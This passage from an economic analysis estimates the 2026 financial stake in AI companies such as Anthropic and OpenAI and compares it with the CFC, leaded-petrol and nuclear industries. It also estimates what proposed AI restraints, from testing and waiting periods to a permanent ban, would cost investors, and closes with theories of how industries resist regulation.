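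Nvidia depends more directly on AI, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI has no public share price. A sale of staff shares that month valued it at $500 billion, but that figure is badly out of date. By November 2026 OpenAI was raising another $30 billion before its own planned listing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

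Adding up valuations causes double counting too. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google to own 13.7%. At the early December price, those holdings were together worth about $450 billion. The market values of Amazon and Alphabet already reflect them, so a total for all three companies would count the holdings twice.

### Revenue now and in 2030

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026, equivalent to $68 billion a year. By the end of October, continued growth had raised annualised revenue to about $81 billion. Actual revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. If sales stayed at the October level for the rest of the year, revenue for 2026 would be about $53 billion, a third less than the $81 billion annualised figure. Actual revenue is the right figure to compare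 with the yearly sales of older industries, while the annualised figure is suited to estimating what a rule adopted today would interrupt.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to estimate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's sales work out to about $46 billion a year for its second quarter and $68 billion for its third, so its July figure was probably between the two. That leaves roughly $32 billion to $54 billion a year for OpenAI.

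Profit is a poor measure of the size of this stake. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented extra computing at short notice and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. It reported a net loss of about $81 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of that loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and it had to record a larger debt as investors valued the shares more highly. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the same half-year.

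Most of the valuation depends on revenue that Anthropic has not yet earned. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if its margin were below 35%.

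To reach that revenue, Anthropic's sales would have to grow by about 50% to 60% a year from their October level. That is much slower than its recent growth, but few companies of this size have grown that fast for several years. The December share price implies even higher revenue. Private funding rounds usually count all potential shares, so the closest comparison with $965 billion is the fully diluted $2.2 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, it would be $780 billion to $1 trillion in 2030. This is only a rough guide, because investors may now expect higher margins or longer-lasting growth.

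PitchBook's figures are conditions for a share price to make sense, not forecasts. A company's sales target is different again, since its managers may be trying to attract investors. Amazon's executives were defending a plan to spend more when they told analysts in October that its cloud business could have revenue of $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. People also quote a figure of $350 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2030, but readers should check whether it began as a company target, an analyst's forecast or a condition for a valuation before using it.

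Past forecasts were mostly too low. Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed that level about five months early, and by October Anthropic alone was close to it. AI experts came closer than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were still too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

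This is good evidence against dismissing the 2030 projections because they are large, but weaker evidence that they will come true, since 18 months of fast growth cannot show when growth will slow. American utilities had seen four decades of steady growth in demand when they ordered their reactors in the early 1970s, and their demand forecasts proved wrong within a few years. A cautious estimate of the stake would list current revenue and the 2030 projections separately, and would not count the projections as money that anyone already has.

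### Who holds the stake

The people who control Anthropic are not the ones with the largest financial interest in it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, through a single share that carries no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. The large Amazon and Google holdings described above generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The founders can therefore accept a costly delay, such as the training delay Anthropic announced in November, without persuading its other investors, though their own wealth still depends on their ordinary shares.

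Staff have a large stake because much of their pay comes as shares or options. The rights that account for the difference between Anthropic's two valuations were worth more than $500 billion in early December, although not all of them belong to staff. For many employees, those rights may be worth more than years of salary, and a limit that halved the share price could cost them more than losing their jobs.

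By the autumn, most of the money from outside investors had not yet been spent on the build-out. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The owners of American nuclear plants, by contrast, had spent their money on concrete and steel and could not recover it. If AI development were restrained, Anthropic's shareholders would mainly lose profits they expect in future, while the cloud companies and their lenders own the buildings and chips.

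Pension savers hold part of the stake through funds that buy shares in every company in an index, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reports that Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. Funds that follow the index will then have to buy Anthropic's shares. Most of these savers never decided to invest in AI, and each has only a little to lose, but there are many of them.

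Measured by spending, AI's customers are a smaller group than its popularity suggests. In the year to the end of September, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million, and 11,900 brought more than $100,000. Those who were already customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Some have probably rebuilt their work around the models, but others could switch to a competitor, so their spending does not measure what they would lose if a rule restricted only one firm.

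Host regions would lose construction work while the data centres are being built, and mainly local taxes and a few permanent jobs afterwards. Louisiana and Texas have this kind of stake in the data centres Meta will rent. The federal government has a broader stake because investment in computing and software supplied much of the growth in American output in early 2026, although Bove showed that this category covers much more than AI. China's government also has a stake, since four of the nine companies in TrendForce's count are Chinese.

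## Putting the four industries on one scale

The world's chemical companies sold about $2.7 billion of CFCs in 1988. OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $100 billion of AI services a year, 37 times as much. Adjusting for inflation cuts the ratio to 13, and measuring each industry against the world economy of its own year cuts it to about 6.

### Three conversions

Constant dollars remove the effect of rising prices. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* gives the standard formula:

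2026 dollars = old dollars × (2026 price index ÷ old year's price index)

The consumer price index tracks what households pay for a typical basket of goods and services. It averaged 118.3 in 1988 and had reached 333.9 by July 2026, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), which reprints the official monthly figures. Values from the table are worth checking against their neighbours, because it misprints February 1983 as 22.0, where the months on either side are 97.8 and 97.9. Using that figure to convert February 1983 prices to July 2026 dollars would multiply them by 15 instead of 3.4.

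Share of output compares an industry with the economy around it:

Share of output = sales in a year ÷ output of the same territory in the same year

CFC makers and AI developers both sell worldwide, so their sales should be compared with world output. World output was $19.5 trillion in 1988 and $118.4 trillion in 2025, the latest year available, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The 2025 figure was 6% higher than the year before, and another 6% rise would bring it to about $125 trillion in 2026.

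The result measures the industry's scale, not its contribution to output. Output includes only the value each firm adds to what it buys from others, whereas sales also include the cost of those purchases. Anthropic pays much of its revenue to cloud companies, so its contribution to output is smaller than its sales.

A firm's dependence on the product needs neither a price index nor an output series:

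Share of own revenue = the firm's sales of the product ÷ all of the firm's sales

The table shows the steps in all three conversions. The AI figure of $100 billion is a round number within a range of $85 billion to $135 billion. The low end adds Anthropic's likely sales for 2026 to the lowest estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue in July. The high end adds Anthropic's annualised revenue in October to the highest estimate for OpenAI.

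| Step | CFCs, 1988 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales worldwide | $2.7 billion | $100 billion |
| Price index, 2026 ÷ year of sale | 333.9 ÷ 118.3 = 2.82 | 1 |
| **Sales in 2026 dollars** | **$7.6 billion** | **$100 billion** |
| World output in that year | $19.5 trillion | $125 trillion |
| **Share of world output** | **0.014%** | **0.08%** |
| Leading firm's sales of the product | DuPont, $0.7 billion | Anthropic, $53 billion |
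| All of that firm's sales | $30 billion | $53 billion |
| **Share of own revenue** | **About 2%** | **100%** |

AI differs most from CFCs in the last line. DuPont could have lost its whole CFC business and stayed almost the same size, while Anthropic sells only AI. But this measure shows how exposed a firm is, not how large its industry is, because a company with one product scores 100% whether it sells $1 million or $100 billion of it. The measure also varies widely within an industry, as it did between Ethyl and DuPont in lead additives. Alphabet would probably fall between DuPont and Anthropic, but its AI sales are mixed with search advertising and ordinary cloud hosting.

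### Why inflation adjustment is not enough

Prices in the United States have risen 2.8-fold since 1988, but output in current dollars has risen more than sixfold, from $5.2 trillion in FRED's *Nominal Gross Domestic Product for United States* to an estimated $32.7 trillion for the whole of 2026. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* puts second-quarter output at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 6.2%, before adjustment for inflation. The estimate for the year assumes the same growth in the fourth quarter.

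Most of the rest of the increase is real growth, because the country has more people and each of them produces more. An industry whose share of the economy has stayed the same since 1988 would therefore look 2.2 times larger in constant dollars. For an industry last measured in 1977, such as lead additives, the figure is 2.9. Adjusting only for inflation makes a present-day industry look too large beside an old one, and the exaggeration is greater for older cases.

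The choice of price index matters too. Economists often prefer the GDP deflator, which covers everything a country produces, not only what households buy. Between 1977 and 2025 consumer prices rose 5.3-fold, while the deflator rose 4.1-fold, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*. Lead additive sales of $550 million in 1977 therefore come to $2.9 billion in 2025 dollars using consumer prices, but $2.3 billion using the deflator. Measuring sales as a share of the same year's output avoids this problem because it requires no price index.

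An industry's share of national output is usually a better guide to its political weight than its sales in constant dollars, because a government weighs the industry's jobs, taxes and customers against the rest of the economy at the time. In 1984 Americans paid about $20 billion for nuclear electricity, or 0.5% of national output. That is worth $64 billion in 2026 dollars, but an industry would need sales of about $160 billion to make up the same share of the American economy today. Constant dollars still suit some questions, such as how much advertising or legal work an industry could afford.

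World output needs more care than national output, because the World Bank converts each country's figure into dollars at that year's exchange rates. World output in dollars jumped 18% between 1985 and 1986, largely because the dollar fell. Dividing 1988 CFC sales by 1985 world output would overstate their share by about half.

### All four industries

The table applies the conversions to the main figures for each industry. "No figure" marks a gap where a guess would add little information.

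| Industry and year | Dollars of the time | 2026 dollars | Share of output | Share of a leading firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | | | | |
| CFCs, world, 1988 | $2.7–3.0 billion | $7.6–8.5 billion | 0.014–0.015% of world | DuPont 2% |
| CFCs, US, 1988 | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.015% of US | No figure |
| Lead additives, US, 1977 | At least $0.55 billion | At least $3.0 billion | 0.026% of US | Ethyl 17%, DuPont 2% |
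| Lead additives, US, 1985 | $0.2–0.37 billion | $0.6–1.1 billion | 0.005–0.009% of US | No figure |
| Nuclear electricity, US, 1984 | $20 billion | $64 billion | 0.5% of US | No figure |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, world, 2026 | $85–135 billion | $85–135 billion | 0.07–0.11% of world | Anthropic 100% |
| **Construction and equipment, per year** | | | | |
| CFC and lead additive plants | No figure | No figure | No figure | Does not apply |
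| Nuclear plants, US, 1985–1989 | $28 billion | $80–90 billion | 0.6% of US | Does not apply |
| Four cloud companies, world, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion | 0.6% of world | Does not apply |

The range for world CFC sales runs from the Los Angeles Times figure to the slightly higher one in *Du Pont*.

CFC sales and AI sales are the most directly comparable figures, because both are worldwide and measure what customers pay the producer. As a share of world output, AI sales are four to eight times as large as CFC sales were. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than the trillions of dollars cited in most accounts of AI would imply.

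Lead and nuclear power are harder to compare with AI because their figures cover only the United States, and we have no figure for the American share of AI sales. If Americans bought everything that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, those sales would be at most 0.41% of American output. If they bought half, the share would be 0.13% to 0.21%, roughly five to eight times that of lead additives in 1977. Nuclear electricity had a larger share than any of these, at 0.5%. Part of that money paid for power lines, so nuclear power may not have exceeded the 0.41% estimate for AI, but it was clearly larger than AI would be if Americans bought only half.

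Data centre construction is most naturally compared with nuclear plant construction. Utilities expected to spend $140 billion on nuclear power over five years in the late 1980s, or about $28 billion a year. That was just under 0.6% of American output, which averaged $4.9 trillion a year over the period. The four cloud companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, which is 26 times the annual nuclear figure before adjusting for inflation and eight or nine times after. If all of it went to American data centres, it would be 2.2% of American output, about four times the nuclear share.

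The four companies also build abroad, and Amazon's total includes its warehouses. If two-thirds of their spending went to data centres in the United States, the share would be 1.5%, less than three times the nuclear share. Including other firms, such as Oracle and SpaceX, would raise it. The whole American build-out is therefore plausibly two to four times the nuclear programme at its height, but nobody appears to have published the breakdown needed to narrow that range.

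The AI build-out also adds to the output it is measured against. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that stronger business investment, driven by AI and software, was one reason the government raised its estimate of growth. But subtracting all $730 billion from American output would raise the share only from 2.2% to 2.3%.

### Testing the choices

Producers' sales may understate the economic stake in CFCs because they leave out most of the business that depended on the chemicals. The cooling equipment that ran on CFCs was worth more than $100 billion in the early 1990s. That was about 1.4% of a year's American output, some 90 times the share from sales of the gas. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont claimed $8 billion of connected business in 1975. This was 0.47% of output, almost the same as nuclear electricity's share in 1984.

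However, counting equipment only for CFCs would make them look more than ten times larger than AI, so AI's equipment has to be counted too. The four cloud companies have spent more than $2 trillion on long-lived assets in their history, which is 6% of a year's American output. Utilities had put $125 billion into nuclear power by early 1985, or 3% of a year's output. On this basis AI is about four times as large as CFCs and twice as large as nuclear power.

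These ratios are rough. The AI total includes foreign sites and servers no longer in use. The nuclear total is too low because it adds dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation, and a dollar in 1970 bought as much as $2.77 did in 1985. Customers also owned the air conditioners, while producers own the reactors and data centres. Even so, counting equipment greatly narrows the gap between CFCs and nuclear power. Nuclear electricity had over 30 times the sales of CFCs in the United States, but relative to output, the reactors had cost only about twice what the cooling equipment was worth.

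Valuation produces the widest gaps, and using it instead of revenue changes the comparison more than any other choice. Albemarle paid $200 million for Ethyl in 1962, which was 0.033% of American output. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.6 trillion in early December 2026, or 4.8% of output, which makes Anthropic about 145 times as large as Ethyl was. Anthropic's sales in 2026 are 0.16% of American output, and Ethyl's lead sales in 1972 were 0.017%, so by current revenue Anthropic is only about ten times as large. Most of the difference between the two ratios is profit that investors hope Anthropic will earn later.

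A narrower definition of the AI industry would count only the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The sales comparison would not change, since it already covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, but nearly all the construction spending would drop out. Anthropic spends about $1 billion a year on property and equipment, or 0.003% of American output. The amount it pays to rent computing is a fairer measure of the resources it uses. It must pay $70.7 billion for this in the year to September 2027, or about 0.2% of output. That is a lot for one company, but only about a third of the share of output that American utilities were spending on reactors.

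AI ranks above CFCs and lead additives when they are measured the same way. Nuclear power also ranks above both, though only narrowly above CFCs when the CFC figure includes everything connected with the gas. AI is ahead of nuclear power on construction but behind it on current sales. The order on sales could change quickly, because Anthropic's sales alone would be about 0.5% of world output in 2030 if it earned the $780 billion or more that its share price seems to require. Lead additives had a larger share of American output than CFCs in 1977 but a smaller one by 1985.

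### Common errors

The errors below nearly always favour the same conclusion, that AI is far too large to compare with anything earlier.

| Error | What it gives | Like for like | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation beside revenue | Anthropic, at $2.2 trillion, is 800 times the CFC industry | AI sales are 4 to 8 times CFC sales, as shares of world output | Only one of the figures is "a year" |
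| World spending divided by US output | Nine firms' spending of $957 billion is 2.9% of output | 0.8% of world output | Some of the firms are Chinese |
| A peak year beside an average | Data-centre spending is 7 times nuclear construction | About 4 times at most | One figure is a long total divided by its years |
| Dollars of different years | Data-centre spending is 26 times nuclear construction | About 4 times at most | The older figure has no price year |

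The ratio of seven comes from spreading the $125 billion that utilities had spent on nuclear construction over the two decades to 1984. Economic output over those years totaled about $38.6 trillion, so nuclear construction averaged 0.3% of output, half the rate that utilities expected for the late 1980s. Using an average is fair only if the AI figure is also an average, and AI spending was far lower a few years ago.

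Dividing worldwide sales by American output makes both industries' shares nearly four times too high, but it barely changes the ratio between them, because world output was 3.7 times American output in 1988 and is about 3.8 times now. The comparison is more misleading when only one industry's sales are divided by American output. For example, comparing AI's worldwide sales as a share of American output (0.31%) with CFC sales as a share of world output (0.014%) makes AI look 22 times as large as CFCs instead of about six.

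## Working out how much of the AI stake a restraint would touch

Most proposals for restraining AI would let companies keep selling their existing models. The stake at risk is the part of the economic stake that a particular restraint would destroy or delay. It may be a few percent of the value of future models for a delay of a few months, and could be most of that value for a permanent ban.

### From testing to a ban

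The table lists five restraints, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Restraint | Revenue that continues | Assets that stand idle | Expected profits at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | All from existing models | None | Sales of a new model while testers examine it |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | All, including from the stronger model | None | Profits from later models arrive late |
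| A pause in large training runs | All from existing models | Training chips, unless firms use them to serve customers | Profits from all new models arrive late |
| A halt to new data centres | All from existing sites | Unfinished buildings | Suppliers' future sales, and any growth that needs more computing |
| A permanent ban on superintelligent systems | All from permitted models | Chips and sites that only banned models would have needed | All profits from banned models |

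In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that involves both testing and waiting. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. This testing costs little unless a model fails. But Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A blocked model earns nothing until its developer fixes it, so a testing law could cost as much as a pause.

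The waiting period would restrict research but not sales. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describes some of the forms a pause could take. In the strictest, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser rule would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including secret work on better models. Under either rule, revenue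 from existing models might rise, because chips that had been training new models would be free to serve customers. That revenue would then offset the loss somewhat, as substitutes did for DuPont.

A halt to new data centres works differently because it limits sales as well as research. Developers could not serve many more customers without more computing, and chip makers would lose orders at once. The cloud companies would lose some growth but would also stop spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for such a halt.

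### The cost of a delay

Profit that arrives later is worth less today. If investors want a return of r a year, a dollar that arrives d years late is worth only e^(−rd) of what it would have been worth on time, where e is about 2.718. So if future models are worth V today and all their profits arrive d years late:

Loss = V − V × e^(−rd) = V(1 − e^(−rd))

With V = $1 trillion, r = 10% and d = 0.25 (three months), e^(−0.025) is 0.9753 and the loss is $24.7 billion, or about 2.5% of V. For short delays, V × r × d gives nearly the same answer.

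| Delay to profits | Loss at r = 10% | Loss at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Six weeks | $11 billion | $23 billion |
| Three months | $25 billion | $49 billion |
| One year | $95 billion | $181 billion |
| 12 years | $699 billion | $909 billion |

Investors usually want a higher return from a risky young company, so 20% may suit an AI developer better than 10%. The AI Futures Project has also proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The 12-year delay applies that date to profits that would otherwise have begun in 2028.

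V should include only the models that a rule delays, not a company's whole valuation.

Idle chips add a separate cost, because the firms have paid for chip life that they will have to buy again when training resumes. For example, if developers owned $200 billion of chips that they had planned to use for the delayed work, and the chips lost value evenly over six years, the life Alphabet expects for its servers, the chips would lose $8.3 billion in value over three months.

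Firms can recover some of this by moving chips to existing models. If they move 60% of the chips and earn just enough to cover those chips' depreciation, they recover $5.0 billion:

Loss = $24.7 billion + $8.3 billion − $5.0 billion = $28.0 billion

If the moved chips earned three times their depreciation, the loss would be only $18 billion. Such earnings are plausible when computing is scarce, as it was in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic rented extra capacity at short notice. But if every developer moved chips to customers at once, prices would probably fall. Chips may also lose value faster than the accounts show. If they had a life of three years instead of six, and their earnings again just covered depreciation, the loss would be $31.4 billion.

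This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- All profits arrive late by the same amount, and none disappear.
- Every competitor waits equally long.
- Investors know when the delay will end.
- Each chip appears only once, as either its owner's depreciation or its tenant's rent.
- The discount rate already covers the cost of borrowing, so interest on loans is not a further loss.

### When only one firm waits

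A firm that waits alone may lose customers for good. If rivals permanently take a share s of its future profits, and the rest arrive late, its loss is:

Loss = V(1 − (1 − s) × e^(−rd))

If the other numbers stay the same and chips are ignored, a three-month delay costs the firm $34 billion if it loses 1% of its future profits to rivals, $73 billion if it loses 5% and $122 billion if it loses 10%. At 5%, the firm already loses more to rivals than it does from the delay itself. Rivals gain most of this extra loss, so the industry as a whole loses much less than the firm that waits.

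In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the commercial case for waiting together. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he said that common limits on the pace of progress would need coordination between companies, some of it with government support. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted alone is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, a gap that Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and competitors.

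Even a rule for all American firms would not cover Chinese ones. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could catch up, and that China was not slowing. Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, s would be smaller than the size of China's industry suggests, but probably not zero.

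A cautious firm might also win some customers. Amodei says a reputation for responsible practices has helped Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes attract customers. He also says the company has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points", so he evidently does not think the benefits of caution always make up for the losses.

### How much delay the 2026 measures would cause

The d in the formula is how long profits are delayed, which can be much shorter or longer than the period written into a rule, as Anthropic's own measures show.

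On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

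*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much later advanced AI would arrive. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of results are not independent. The table converts these estimates to dollars, again with V = $1 trillion and r = 10%.

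| Measure | Estimated delay to advanced AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 4–5 weeks | $8–10 billion |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | $29–41 billion |

The six-week delay achieves so little because other research at Anthropic continues. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect, but only slightly. A waiting period is more effective because it applies again to each new AI model. But researchers can carry on with the previous one, which is only a little worse, so the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. These estimates assume that companies keep to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

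A late model can still cost more than the table shows. If Anthropic releases its next product six weeks late, it loses six weeks of sales from that product even if later models arrive almost on time. For every $1 trillion of future value, the pretraining delay therefore costs between about $0.5 billion and the $11 billion that the firm would lose if all its profits came six weeks late. This range leaves out staff time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

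These measures are cheap largely because they delay so little, and critics think they are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. A 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That delay would cost $95 billion to $181 billion for each $1 trillion of future value, roughly two to six times as much as the 60–90 day wait. Lifland wants many years of slowdown and an international agreement, which would cost even more.

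### What share prices reveal

Investors had two chances in 2026 to react to news of a slowdown. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. Asian markets reacted first. SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, fell by more than 6% in South Korea, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by 10% in Japan (凤凰网, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026). When American markets opened on Monday, Nvidia fell by more than 3% and an index of chip makers by almost 6%, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026).

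Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expected a slowdown to hurt companies that sell data-centre equipment much more than the cloud companies that buy it. The cloud companies could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue might keep rising while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow improved after it cut back on building warehouses following the pandemic. So the largest spenders on AI may not have the most to lose from a limit on building.

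Other news that day makes the size of the reaction hard to interpret. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising, and Luria doubted that the developers were slowing down. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, closed down only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). General bad news might explain a fall in all technology shares, but it explains less well why shares in chip makers fell while shares in some of their biggest customers rose.

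Anthropic's announcement in November should have been a more direct test, since the company was delaying its own work while rivals carried on. If investors had expected all of its profits to arrive six weeks late, its value should have fallen by about 1.1%, or $14 billion. Instead, its shares closed 15.9% higher, adding $190 billion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

The $190 billion rise cannot all be attributed to the delay. Many other AI companies rose that day, including Alphabet by 7.4%, and some buyers probably thought Anthropic was cheap after its shares had fallen below their offer price. There were also rumours that its November revenue was better than expected, and one analyst forecast that annualised revenue had grown by about 10% that month (金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026)). The shares had already risen by 11% on the previous trading day, before the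 announcement (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)). A 1% loss from the delay would be undetectable among movements of this size, but a 10% loss would be easier to detect, so the rise is modest evidence that investors did not expect the delay to drive away many customers.

### A permanent ban and the value of unbuilt models

In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, presented a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill's official summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

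The stake at risk depends largely on the definition of superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The bill's official summary is broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate part covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read strictly, the broader definition could cover models that companies already sell or are about to sell, which would put present revenue at risk too.

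On a looser reading, present sales would continue. One can estimate the loss by splitting V between models above the line and models below it. If banned models account for 60% of a V of $1 trillion, the ban destroys $600 billion. If the pause then delays the permitted models by two years, it costs another $73 billion. The total of $673 billion is about 27 times the cost of a three-month delay. The 60% and the two years are guesses, and the bill sets no date for the pause to end.

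Anthropic's valuation rests mostly on revenue it has not yet earned, so a restraint could put a large share of it at risk. While preparing its share sale, the company told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). That is about 370 times the company's annualised revenue in October.

A rough calculation supports this. If Anthropic's sales stayed at $81 billion a year for ever and it kept 45% after the direct costs of serving customers, it would have about $36 billion a year. Even with no spending on research or anything else, that income would be worth only about $365 billion at a 10% discount rate, less than a quarter of the $1.6 trillion at which investors valued its existing shares in early December. A lasting limit could therefore remove most of the company's value even if its present sales continued.

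How much of the AI stake a ban on developing better models would remove depends on whether growth requires them. Businesses are still learning to use the existing models, so sales could grow for years under a ban, and developers would save much of what they now spend on research. But competitors could catch up with the leaders and then cut prices. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's value depends heavily on its margin, so price cuts could hurt investors badly even if customers bought much more AI.

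Even a small restraint can put some of this value at risk if investors see it as a step towards a larger one. With the same numbers, a rule that raised the chance of a permanent ban by five percentage points would cut the value of future models by $30 billion, more than a guaranteed three-month delay would.

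## Judging how a stake turns into political resistance

A firm that stands to lose from a rule may fight it, accept it or, like DuPont, end up campaigning for it. Economists and political scientists have several theories about which it will do, and they differ on whether an industry's total size matters. Some are based instead on concentration (how few firms or people share the loss) or exposure (how much of its income or wealth each one would lose).

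### Small groups with much to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some interests organise while others do not. A campaign that defeats a rule helps everyone the rule would have hurt, even those who paid nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A member will fund the campaign alone only if its own share of the expected gain exceeds the whole cost.

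Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would make the rule five percentage points less likely to pass. The campaign is then worth $500 million to the industry. If five firms share the loss equally, each can expect to gain $100 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. If the same loss fell equally on 100 million customers, each could expect to gain $5, and hardly any would bother to contribute.

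Resistance should therefore rise with concentration. The size of the industry's total loss matters only until one firm's share of it is large enough to justify acting alone, which in this example happens once the total exceeds $5 billion. Concentration does not set AI apart from the older industries, since a handful of developers build the leading AI models and only four companies sold lead additives in America.

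### Firms that want rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, because a government can keep out competitors, restrict substitutes and keep prices up. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where many farms used them, and to set tighter limits where railways carried goods over the short distances at which lorries could compete.

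Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why firms rarely get everything they want. A politician who favours producers loses support among customers, and will stop when the next favour would lose more support than it gains. Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) adds the effect of waste. If a favour takes $100 from customers but gives producers only $60, because people buy less at the higher price, customers have more reason to oppose it than producers have to defend it.

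By the same logic, when an industry does more harm than good, its victims have more at stake than its owners. On the EPA's figures, this was true of the CFC industry. But victims who are scattered or not yet born cannot easily apply pressure, so Olson's problem favours the owners. A larger industry has more money to spend on politics but may also do more harm, so on these theories its size alone does not predict who will win.

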